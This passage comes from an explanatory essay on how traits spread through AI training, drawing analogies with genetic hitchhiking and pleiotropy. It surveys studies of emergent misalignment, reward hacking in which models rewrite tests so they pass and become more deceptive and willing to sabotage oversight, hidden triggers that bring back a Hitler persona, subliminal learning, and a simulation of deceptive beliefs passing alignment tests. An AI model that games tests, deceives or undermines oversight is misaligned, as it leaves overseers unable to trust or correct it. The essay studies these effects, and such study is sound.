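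Adding this feature made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity also perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal.

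This is the best evidence for mediation, because unrelated side effects would be unlikely to rise and fall with one feature. It is weaker than the evidence from holding blood pressure constant, because subtracting a direction from a model's activity can also disturb anything that overlaps with that direction.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is consistent with the features having formed during pre-training. To show that the stories created the features, researchers would have to train a model without those stories.

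There is probably more than one driving trait. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control or violated privacy, while models trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions typically differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour, four times the difference expected from the choice of test items.

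Li and colleagues tested whether one direction explains every case of misalignment. In the open model Olmo, the directions for misalignment from medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 per cent. If a single trait causes the other behaviour changes, it differs from one dataset to another.

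Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a different mediator in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, the default character that a chat model shows without special instructions. They trained 120 models on four behaviours under 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Behaviours spread less to other prompts when the training prompt put the model far from its default state. The correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another.

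In another experiment, the researchers first trained the model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it did by default, then taught it sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, under that prompt. The gap in sycophancy between the playful prompt and the others fell from 26 points to 5.6. When they first trained the model to respond to the playful prompt as some other character, the gap fell only to between 11 and 14 points. The larger reduction from matching the default behaviour supports the proposal.

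### Inferring a character

If training favours the sort of character who would write the examples, even harmless examples should have wide effects when they point to a particular person. In 2025 Betley and other researchers reported this effect and called it "weird generalization". According to Dubiński and colleagues, the training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. The 90 questions also asked for an unusual answer format.

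In a rerun with GPT-4.1, when a question asked for that format, the models gave Hitler's name as their own 31 per cent of the time, and 11 per cent of their answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned. Without the format they behaved normally. Liking Wagner is harmless, so the misalignment cannot be a simple extension of harmful behaviour in the examples. It could still reflect an association in the pre-training text, which often mentions Hitler's tastes and crimes together.

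*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not after fine-tuning on popular ones. Betley and colleagues produced it with number sequences generated by a model instructed to be evil. Those sequences may also have carried the model's traits in ways no reader would notice, as in subliminal learning.

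Reinforcement learning avoids that problem, because the model learns from scores instead of another model's text. Wang and colleagues used it to reward incorrect answers from o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. This model also became broadly misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. This suggests the model had already learned such a persona in earlier training.

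Li and colleagues doubt that fine-tuned models have simply adopted an evil character. They used the original model's activity to measure how far each test prompt was from the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, answers became less harmful as this distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.73. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer with the strongest correlation, so individual prompts are probably less predictable. When they instructed models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the average correlation was close to zero, although it varied widely between models.

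The tangent kernel would predict such a decline. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's activity before fine-tuning predicts how aligned its answers will be afterwards. Shared parameters therefore seem to explain where the change spreads, while a change of character better explains why the new answers resemble each other.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on politically slanted answers about economics with the original model given only five of those answers in its instructions. This comparison suggests a way to distinguish an inference about character from the further effects of training. If the examples merely reveal a character, putting five of them in the instructions should cause much of the same shift as fine-tuning.

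### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by changing a program's tests so they always pass. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to do this in a realistic training environment became misaligned in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, later safety training removed the misalignment in ordinary conversations, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools.

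Wang and colleagues had found a narrower effect. A model that learned to cheat on real programming problems scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona feature was also more active, so measuring that feature detected a change that the main test missed.

In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose when models began to hack, but not in runs that never learned to hack. To test the inference explanation, the researchers trained a model before reinforcement learning on invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief, even in debate, and described its own hacking more favourably, but it still became misaligned.

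The documents did not prevent the effect, which suggests that it depends on more than what the model would say about the morality of hacking. The researchers call the belief shallow, and it may not have affected the parts of the network that reinforcement learning changed. By contrast, telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced misalignment almost to the level of models that never hacked.

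### Inoculation prompting

This remedy is called inoculation prompting. A developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when people use the model. In the simplest test by Tan and colleagues, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

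The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" had a similar effect on emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow task. A similarly worded instruction that did not describe the bad behaviour had no effect, so the instruction's content matters.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In the training equation, the instruction shrinks the prediction gap for the unwanted trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) supports this account. Inoculation failed to suppress hate speech in models that refused to produce it even with the instruction, because the instruction had not made the training answers any more likely.

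Inoculation removes the pressure to learn one trait while both remain in every example. It differs from recombination, which would require some examples in Spanish without capitals, or in capitals without Spanish, and the data contained neither. A closer comparison is with breeders who keep their dogs in heated kennels and so stop favouring thick coats.

Inoculation can separate traits that always occur together, so its success doesn't show whether the original link came from the data or from shared parameters. That success fits well with the idea that the model infers a character from the bad answers, since the instruction gives another reason for them. But the instruction also makes the prediction gap smaller, which would reduce the side effects even without such an inference.

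A model can also retain the unwanted trait and show it when triggered. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated almost every time when the training instruction was present and hardly ever without it. Dubiński and colleagues found that the triggers can be much less obvious. They repeated the Hitler experiment with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the persona in a substantial share of answers.

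Anthropic reported better results in reinforcement learning, where inoculation reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. Its models learned from their own answers and reasoned in writing, and Dubiński and colleagues found that both conditions help. After GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers, the training instruction triggered misalignment in 11.6 per cent of answers if GPT-4.1 had written the training examples itself, and in 21.6 per cent if another model had written them.

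### Mixing in ordinary data

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples from the same field. Misalignment appeared when 75 per cent of the code was insecure or 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5 per cent bad data.

Later training on good examples also reduced misalignment. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it in a model trained on insecure code, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. But the model wrote insecure code more often after training on health advice than after training on secure code. The broad misalignment can therefore largely disappear while more of the insecure coding remains, so writing insecure code does not itself drive the other bad behaviour.

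Recovery may be less rapid than it looks. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found that the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared when they accounted for differences in answer length.

Mixing in safe data resembles recombination only if it puts the bad behaviour and its usual context into new combinations. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20 per cent were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

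Linkage disequilibrium (D) explains what went wrong. Fish and poison each occurred in 20 per cent of the recipes, and always together, so D was 0.2 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.16. If only 4 per cent of the recipes had contained both, D would have been zero. The safe recipes lowered the proportion of poisonous ones, but because none of them contained fish, they also made fish a perfect predictor of poison. Imitating recombination would have required adding safe fish recipes, or poisonous recipes without fish.

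The same thing happened when they mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But telling it to answer in a code template raised the rate to 25 per cent, and to 22 per cent when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. Training on ordinary conversations after the insecure code worked better. The rate with the template was 0.41 per cent after 10,000 conversations.

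### Why training finds the general solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to produce a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal. After training on 6,000 bad answers to medical questions, the model answered about 60 per cent of medical questions badly and was misaligned on about 40 per cent of general ones. When they added good advice from other fields, the model was still broadly misaligned with only a sixth of the data bad. When they diluted the bad advice enough to remove the broad misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

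They succeeded by adding a penalty to the loss to keep the model's answers outside medicine close to the original's. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The new model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The architecture therefore allows a narrow solution, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

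The researchers compared the two solutions in three ways, using several fine-tuning methods. To measure efficiency, they scaled each solution's parameter changes up and down and recorded the loss on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss with smaller changes. This matters because gradient descent tends to find the smallest parameter change that gives the new answers.

To measure stability, they mixed noise into the changes:

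x′ = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y

Here x is the list of parameter changes, y is random noise at right angles to it, and ε (epsilon) sets the amount of noise. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level. When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training it on the medical data, it became broadly misaligned.

Surprisingly, the general solution also fits the medical examples better. The researchers suggest that this is because a narrow model has to recognise when a question is medical, and its loss rises sharply when it fails to. Suppose it gives the bad answer a probability of 98 per cent on 95 medical questions out of 100, but mistakes the other five for non-medical ones and gives the bad answer only 1 per cent. Its average loss, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability, is 0.25. A general model that gives the bad answer a probability of 90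 per cent on every question has a loss of 0.11. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why the network has such an efficient representation of general misalignment.

Zhang and colleagues looked for other solutions by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned.

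### Penalties and frozen layers

Unlike recombination, the KL penalty counteracts the link between the narrow and broad changes without removing its cause. As pleiotropy predicts, the broad change in the medical experiment returned as soon as the penalty was removed, even though the training data still contained only medical questions. The penalty is more like the deliberate selection against a correlated response that made the two parts of the radish flower diverge.

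Zhao and colleagues used a KL penalty to preserve a model's existing character during reinforcement learning. The penalty reduced the rate of reward hacking from 42 to 55 per cent, depending on the prompt, to at most 0.2 per cent, and the model still became more accurate at its task.

Penalties on the parameters are much less effective. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one field and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in that field and in others. They converted each rate into a position on a bell curve, where 50 per cent becomes 0 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. Plotted against each other, the converted rates inside and outside the training field lay close to a straight line, which was roughly the same for models of different sizes and families.

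Changing the weight decay, learning rate or length of training mostly moved a model along the line. These changes reduced side effects mainly by weakening what the model had learned in the training field, much as a penalty on distance did in the example of the spillover theorem.

The slope depended on which layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. When they trained on medical advice and measured unsafe advice about home repairs, the slope was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. The pattern held for all ten pairs of fields they tested for unsafe advice, but sycophancy spread equally whichever layers they trained.

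Both kinds of pleiotropy could explain the result for unsafe advice. Early layers may serve more behaviours than late ones, which would fit independent pleiotropy. The other kind would fit if the network represents a character in its middle layers, where steering had the strongest effect, because changes to the last layers would then come too late to alter it. Recombination offers no similar choice of where changes can occur. A closer analogy to changing only the last layers would be a breeder editing only genes that act late in development.

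## Rewarded quirks and inheritance between models

Fine-tuning on fixed examples changes a single network, so there are no competing versions among which hitchhiking could occur. Reinforcement learning comes closer, because the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes each whole answer more or less likely. Inheritance also occurs when developers build new models from old ones.

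### One score for a whole answer

GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores them. An answer's credit is its score minus the group's average. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that if an answer is scored only at the end, every token in it, including filler, gets the same credit.

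Suppose a model answers a physics question four times. Checking the units leads to the correct answer, and opening with "Great question" makes no difference.

| Answer | Checks the units | "Great question" | Score | Credit for every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | No | No | 0 | −0.5 |

The credits for checking the units add up to +1, while those for the opening cancel out. If the model had sampled only answers 1 and 4, checking and the opening would each have received +0.5. Training would then have made "Great question" more likely only because it was in the same answer as the check. This is hitchhiking for that one step, because the answers differ, each is credited as a whole, and some become more likely at the expense of others.

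More samples separate the useful part from the accidental one, as recombination does, because the opening appears in answers both with and without the check. Suppose the model samples 800 pairs of answers, and the check and the opening each appear independently in half of the answers. The scores differ in about 400 pairs, and the answer with the check always scores higher. In about 200 of those 400 pairs, only one answer has the opening. Training pushes the opening up in roughly 100 of these and down in the other 100, leaving a net of typically about 14 pushes in either direction.

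If a single parameter controls the opening, the push on it is the covariance within the group between having the opening and the score. The same quantity gave the change in average length in the insect example. The covariance is zero if every answer has the opening or every answer gets the same score. Mishra and colleagues point out that GRPO therefore learns nothing from questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

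Sampling can't separate two behaviours that the model itself links. Suppose a model checks the units in half its answers, and ends 80 per cent of those answers with "Hope this helps" but only 20 per cent of the others. If training makes it check every time, the phrase will go from 50 to 80 per cent of answers. The model will be no more likely than before to add the phrase after a check, because on average the phrase gets no credit of its own. This is closer to mediated pleiotropy than to hitchhiking, since the phrase spreads only because the check triggers it. If the phrase instead came first and made the check more likely, it would get credit for doing so.

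Whole-answer credit therefore adds noise but no trend on average, though the noise can be large. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) divides a token's credit into its own contribution and "aliased credit" from all the other tokens. If an answer has 400 tokens that contribute independently and equally, the aliased part has 399 times the variance of the token's own part.

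The same problem arises when a model uses software tools. *TACO* (2026) notes that GRPO reinforces a tool call whenever the final answer is correct, even if the call contributed nothing, and penalises a correct early step if a later call makes the answer wrong. To fix this, it scores each call separately.

### Random rewards

A behaviour can also spread when the reward favours no behaviour. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of the 500 problems in MATH-500.

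| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

A reward set by a coin toss has no covariance with anything in an answer, so on average it can't favour a useful step or a phrase that accompanies one. But during training with this reward, the share of answers in which the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning rose from 65 to 95.6 per cent, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time and answers without it 28 per cent.

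Shao and colleagues tested whether writing code caused the improvement. When they made the untrained model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15 points. When they withheld the reward from answers containing "python", rewarding boxed answers no longer helped, though rewarding wrong answers still did. Writing code seems to explain much, but not all, of the gain.

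The reason random rewards made code more common is less clear. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which caps how much one round of training can change a token's probability. The cap is a fraction of the old probability, so with a 20 per cent cap, a token with a probability of 50 per cent can rise by 10 percentage points, but one with a probability of 1 per cent can rise by only 0.2. This could favour habits the model already has. Without clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance, much as the frequency of a neutral allele drifts. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* states the clipping explanation more firmly.

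Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue instead that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark released after the model, it did so in none. Wu and colleagues then trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards produced steady gains and random rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorised shortcuts, and looks for the layers that activate them.

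Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the clipping bias is too small to explain the improvement. They also found gains in Llama and QwQ models, which counts against an explanation specific to Qwen. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that none of this is enough. They took two versions of the open model OLMo 2, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, when training had moved on to more carefully chosen text. They trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times over, and tested them on newly generated problems. With answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later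 one 4.5. With answers written by the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. Because both versions learned from the same answers, the quality of the answers can't explain the difference between them.

The averages depend heavily on chance. With the earlier version's answers, one run raised the later model from 13.5 to 80 per cent and accounts for over 90 per cent of the average gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

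Whichever explanation is right, the code was not a hitchhiker, because the reward favoured nothing that the code could have accompanied. The spread of a habit during reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence of what the reward favours. To find out, developers have to examine the scores, as OpenAI did when its models started talking about goblins.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words became more common still with GPT-5.4, especially in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style with its own system prompt. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the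 mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. It compared answers to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the reward scored the answers with these words higher. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given high rewards for creature metaphors. If the words themselves raised the score, they were selected directly rather than hitchhiking on another rewarded trait.

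The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways. If the reward depended on playfulness but not on goblins, there would be selection *of* the word but not selection *for* it. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the answer would settle the question, much as the yeast cross did for ELO1. OpenAI's explanation is still more likely, since a creature metaphor is itself playful, and the Nerdy prompt included an instruction to use language playfully.

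The reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Shared parameters would explain this well. If training raises the model's score for "goblin" by 0.7 in every context, a small probability roughly doubles, whether it started at 1 in 100 with the prompt or 1 in 10,000 without it. In the training equation, the tangent kernel between the two contexts would have to be nearly as large as the kernel within one. The closest idea in genetics is pleiotropy, because a change made for one setting also affects another.

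The words then passed from one model to the next. OpenAI uses some of its models' outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did. This comparison does not isolate the effect of inheritance, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause, and the reward may have acted on that model too.

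This reuse of outputs is the only stage that could be hitchhiking. A company might have 1,000 candidate answers, 20 of which mention goblins, and keep the 100 that explain things most vividly. If 8 of those 100 mention goblins, the share has risen from 2 to 8 per cent, although nobody chose an answer for its goblins. This would count as hitchhiking because the answers differ and the company copies only some of them, each one whole. If the company picked answers at random, the goblin share would be expected to stay at 2 per cent, and if it picked them with the Nerdy reward, the selection would be direct again. OpenAI doesn't say how it chose the outputs, so it isn't known whether this inheritance involved hitchhiking.

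OpenAI addressed the habit at different stages. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward that favoured creatures, which ended the direct selection. It also filtered out training data containing the words, which interrupted the inheritance. For GPT-5.5, which was already in training, it added an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool, but this only suppressed the habit.

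### Where models are copied

Developers also copy whole models, or large parts of them. Hitchhiking requires coexisting variants that reproduce at different rates, inheritance in blocks, and limited recombination. Common ways of copying models meet these requirements to different degrees.

| Practice | Coexisting variants | Inheritance in blocks | Differential reproduction | Limited recombination |
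|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a checkpoint | Yes | Yes | If later models start from the winner | Yes |
| Population-based training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | For one step | Only in scoring | By weighting | No |
| Merging models | Yes | Partly | If developers select what to merge | No |
| Training on earlier outputs | Yes | Whole answers | If someone selects models or answers | Unless developers edit or mix the data |

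A checkpoint is a copy of a network saved during training. Suppose a developer saves ten, three of which have an odd habit that doesn't affect coding, and keeps the one that codes best. That checkpoint has a 30 per cent chance of having the habit. If it does, every model trained from it will inherit the habit unless later training removes it. Choosing a checkpoint once only sorts the existing copies, as Sober's toy sorts balls, so the habit spreads only if other models are trained from the chosen one.

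In population-based training, many networks train at the same time. The program periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best, then slightly alters the copies' training settings, such as the learning rate. This method is the closest match to the bacteria. If one network out of 20 performs best and its copies take over, a harmless habit that only it had goes from 5 to 100 per cent of the population. The settings can hitchhike too, because the program copies them together with the weights. A mediocre learning rate can take over because it belonged to a network with a lucky start. Between rounds of copying, however, each network keeps learning by gradient descent, which can correct a habit that raises the loss.

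Evolution strategies, which Hoy and colleagues used on a language model, give each altered copy a single score, so a useless change gets credit if it is in a high-scoring copy. With 30 copies, the chance correlation between a useless change and the score is typically about 0.18. In a model with a million equally important parameters, the true correlation for any one of them would be 0.001. This explains why nearly all the movement that Hoy and colleagues measured was noise. But no copy survives to the next step, and each set of alterations is independent of the last, so the useless changes that get credit differ at every step and follow no trend. The same is true of the mutate-and-select procedure with one network.

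The simplest way to merge two models is to average their parameters, usually after fine-tuning both from the same original. If only one of them has a quirk, the merged model gets half of the parameter change that produced it. Some methods instead take whole layers from different models, which is more like recombination. These methods could separate a skill from a quirk if the two depended on different layers, but many behaviours depend on the same layers.

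Developers can also train a new model on the outputs of an older one, often because the new one is smaller and cheaper to run. In this process, called distillation, the older model is the teacher and the newer one is the student. If many developers choose the same teacher because it's good at mathematics, its other habits may spread to their models as well. Removing every training example that shows an unwanted habit does not always stop the student from acquiring it.

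### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through seemingly unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) largely repeated the procedure and describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

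In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, whose team did the original work, explains that the numbers a teacher model writes carry a kind of fingerprint of that model. Changing the teacher's favourite animal also slightly changes its numbers, and a student trained on them partly picks up the preference. The effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same base model.

The two-parameter network used earlier to illustrate pleiotropy can show how this works. Let the output for numbers be a + 0.5b and the preference for owls be b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its b by 1, and therefore its number output by 0.5. A student with the same starting parameters then learns to match that number output. Gradient descent raises the student's a by 0.4 and its b by 0.2, so its preference for owls increases even though it was trained only on numbers.

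The general argument is just as short. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters since the shared start. For a number prompt x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about ∇f(x) · Δ. A step on half the squared error moves the student by η × (∇f(x) · Δ) × ∇f(x), and its movement along the teacher's change is therefore

student's step · Δ = η × (∇f(x) · Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the original theorem guarantees this only near the shared start. A teacher that has moved farther from that start gives a clearer signal at first, but the student's later steps may not stay aligned with the teacher's change.

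Moving towards the teacher's parameters does not guarantee that the student will acquire any particular preference. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, therefore analyse the outputs. In their case, a teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits and also has some extra, untrained outputs. The student learns only to copy those extra outputs on images of random noise, but it becomes much better than chance at recognising digits.

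In the simplest version, the effect passes through the tangent kernel twice, from digits to the extra outputs in the teacher and from the extra outputs back to digits in the student. If both models start with the same parameters, the two steps have the same sign. For example, if liking owls lowered the number output instead of raising it, the teacher would write lower numbers, and a student that learned to write lower numbers would like owls more. If the models start with different parameters, the signs may differ. If the student's preference for owls were −b, matching the teacher's numbers in the earlier example would make the student like owls less.

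Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much the shared start matters by varying what teacher and student had in common. They used small open Pythia models, most with 160 million parameters, and counted how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than did any student in a control group trained on an ordinary model's numbers.

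| Starting weights | Order of pre-training text | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same | Different | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different | Same | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different | Different | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the result in the last row is far above chance, so a shared start isn't necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger in these models. In the OLMo family, sharing the complete model also had the largest effect, with a median increase of 9.6 points. Sharing only the starting weights gave 2.1 points, slightly less than sharing only the pre-training text. The effect seems to depend on how similar the finished models are, and shared starting weights are only one reason for that similarity.

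Simple number frequencies carry some of the signal. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher's answers began with each number, then built new lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. These lists still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the width of the thin matrices in LoRA and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One model named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 per cent with the system prompt used in training and in 19.9 per cent with another. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect in three larger models when all the weights were trained. But Tang and colleagues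 produced the effect in Pythia by training all the weights with plain gradient descent, so it can't be purely an artefact of LoRA. It may be harder to produce in some models and with some training settings.

Subliminal learning is closer to pleiotropy than to hitchhiking. The teacher's preference reaches the student because some of the same parameters affect both the numbers a model generates and the animals it prefers. The preference isn't a separate item in the data that a filter could remove. As in hitchhiking, it travels with data chosen for another reason, but subliminal learning needs only one teacher and one student, with no population in which rival versions compete.

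Subliminal learning could still be a means of inheritance in a process that involves hitchhiking. If developers choose one of several teacher models for its skill at mathematics, and subliminal learning passes that teacher's preference for owls to all of the students, each student acquires the preference through gradient updates, but it becomes common because the teacher chosen for its mathematical skill also had it.

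### A simulated population of models

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) models selection among whole AI systems. Each simulated model is a set of beliefs, and each belief has a signal (how good it looks on an alignment test) and a value (how much good or harm it really does). A model's fitness is the average signal of the beliefs that the test activates, and fitter models are more likely to become parents. In the basic version, each child inherits all of one parent's beliefs unchanged. Some versions add mutation, which replaces individual beliefs at random.

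A harmful belief can spread in this population as a hitchhiker, copied along with a model's other beliefs. This can happen when the belief lowers the model's score but the others make up for it, or when the test never activates the belief. Suppose one model has beliefs with signals of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2, and another has three beliefs with signals of 0.3 each. The first model leaves more copies because its average signal is 0.5 and the second's is 0.3, so the belief with a signal of −0.2 spreads too.

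Now suppose that the belief with a signal of 0.9 has a value of −0.7. It looks good on the test, so it spreads even without the other two. Selection favors its signal directly, and the same belief causes the harm. The closest comparison is an allele with antagonistic pleiotropy.

Replacing beliefs one at a time would distinguish the two. The model's average rises to 0.85 without the belief at −0.2 and falls to 0.3 without the one at 0.9. Exchanging beliefs between models would rid the population of the hitchhiker but help the deceptive belief spread, and only a better test would select against the deceptive belief.

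Eicher's main results concern the directly selected kind. In the simulation, Eicher counts a belief as deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. This definition leaves out passengers with negative signals. When signal and value are unrelated, the share of deceptive beliefs starts at a quarter and rises to 34.7 per cent on average. When they are perfectly correlated, no beliefs are deceptive. The strength of selection makes little difference to the final share.

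In another version, Eicher draws beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive groups. When the deceptive group supplies 10 per cent of the beliefs, the final share of deceptive beliefs is 31.8 per cent. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because some beliefs from the neutral group can also count as deceptive.

Eicher describes hitchhiking in a version of the simulation where a test question activates beliefs that resemble it. He writes that this activation by similarity, together with mutation, lets beliefs with weak signals "piggy back" on beliefs with strong ones, and he compares the effect to genetic linkage. At the strongest selection tested, average fitness was 0.71 with similarity alone, 0.96 with mutation alone and 0.99 with both. But higher fitness does not show that more beliefs hitchhiked. Measuring that would require tracking beliefs with weak or negative signals and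 comparing how far they spread in models with and without strong-signal beliefs to accompany them.

The remedies Eicher tested mostly address deception. On its own, making the test better at detecting true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered fitness. Combining that with mutation and with questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs reduced the share by 8.7 points and left fitness about the same. None of the versions lets a child combine the beliefs of two parents, so the simulation can't show how well recombination would work.

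The simulation contains no neural networks. It assumes that a model can gain or lose beliefs one at a time, which is the condition that real networks seem least likely to meet. If changing one belief in a network also changes others, it becomes much harder to tell a passenger from a side effect.

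## Arguments about AI risk that rely on traits carried along by selection

The difference between a passenger and a side effect matters for an argument about AI risk that has four steps:

1. Training selects on the behaviour that developers measure.
2. Selection carries unmeasured traits along with the measured ones.
3. Trained models therefore acquire traits that nobody chose.
4. Some of these traits are harmful, and they persist.

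Writers seldom present the argument in these steps, and some reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. The first step is hard to dispute, since a loss or a reward usually scores what a model does, not why. The third follows from the first two, but the second could refer to either hitchhiking or pleiotropy, and the conclusion depends on which.

### If the traits are passengers

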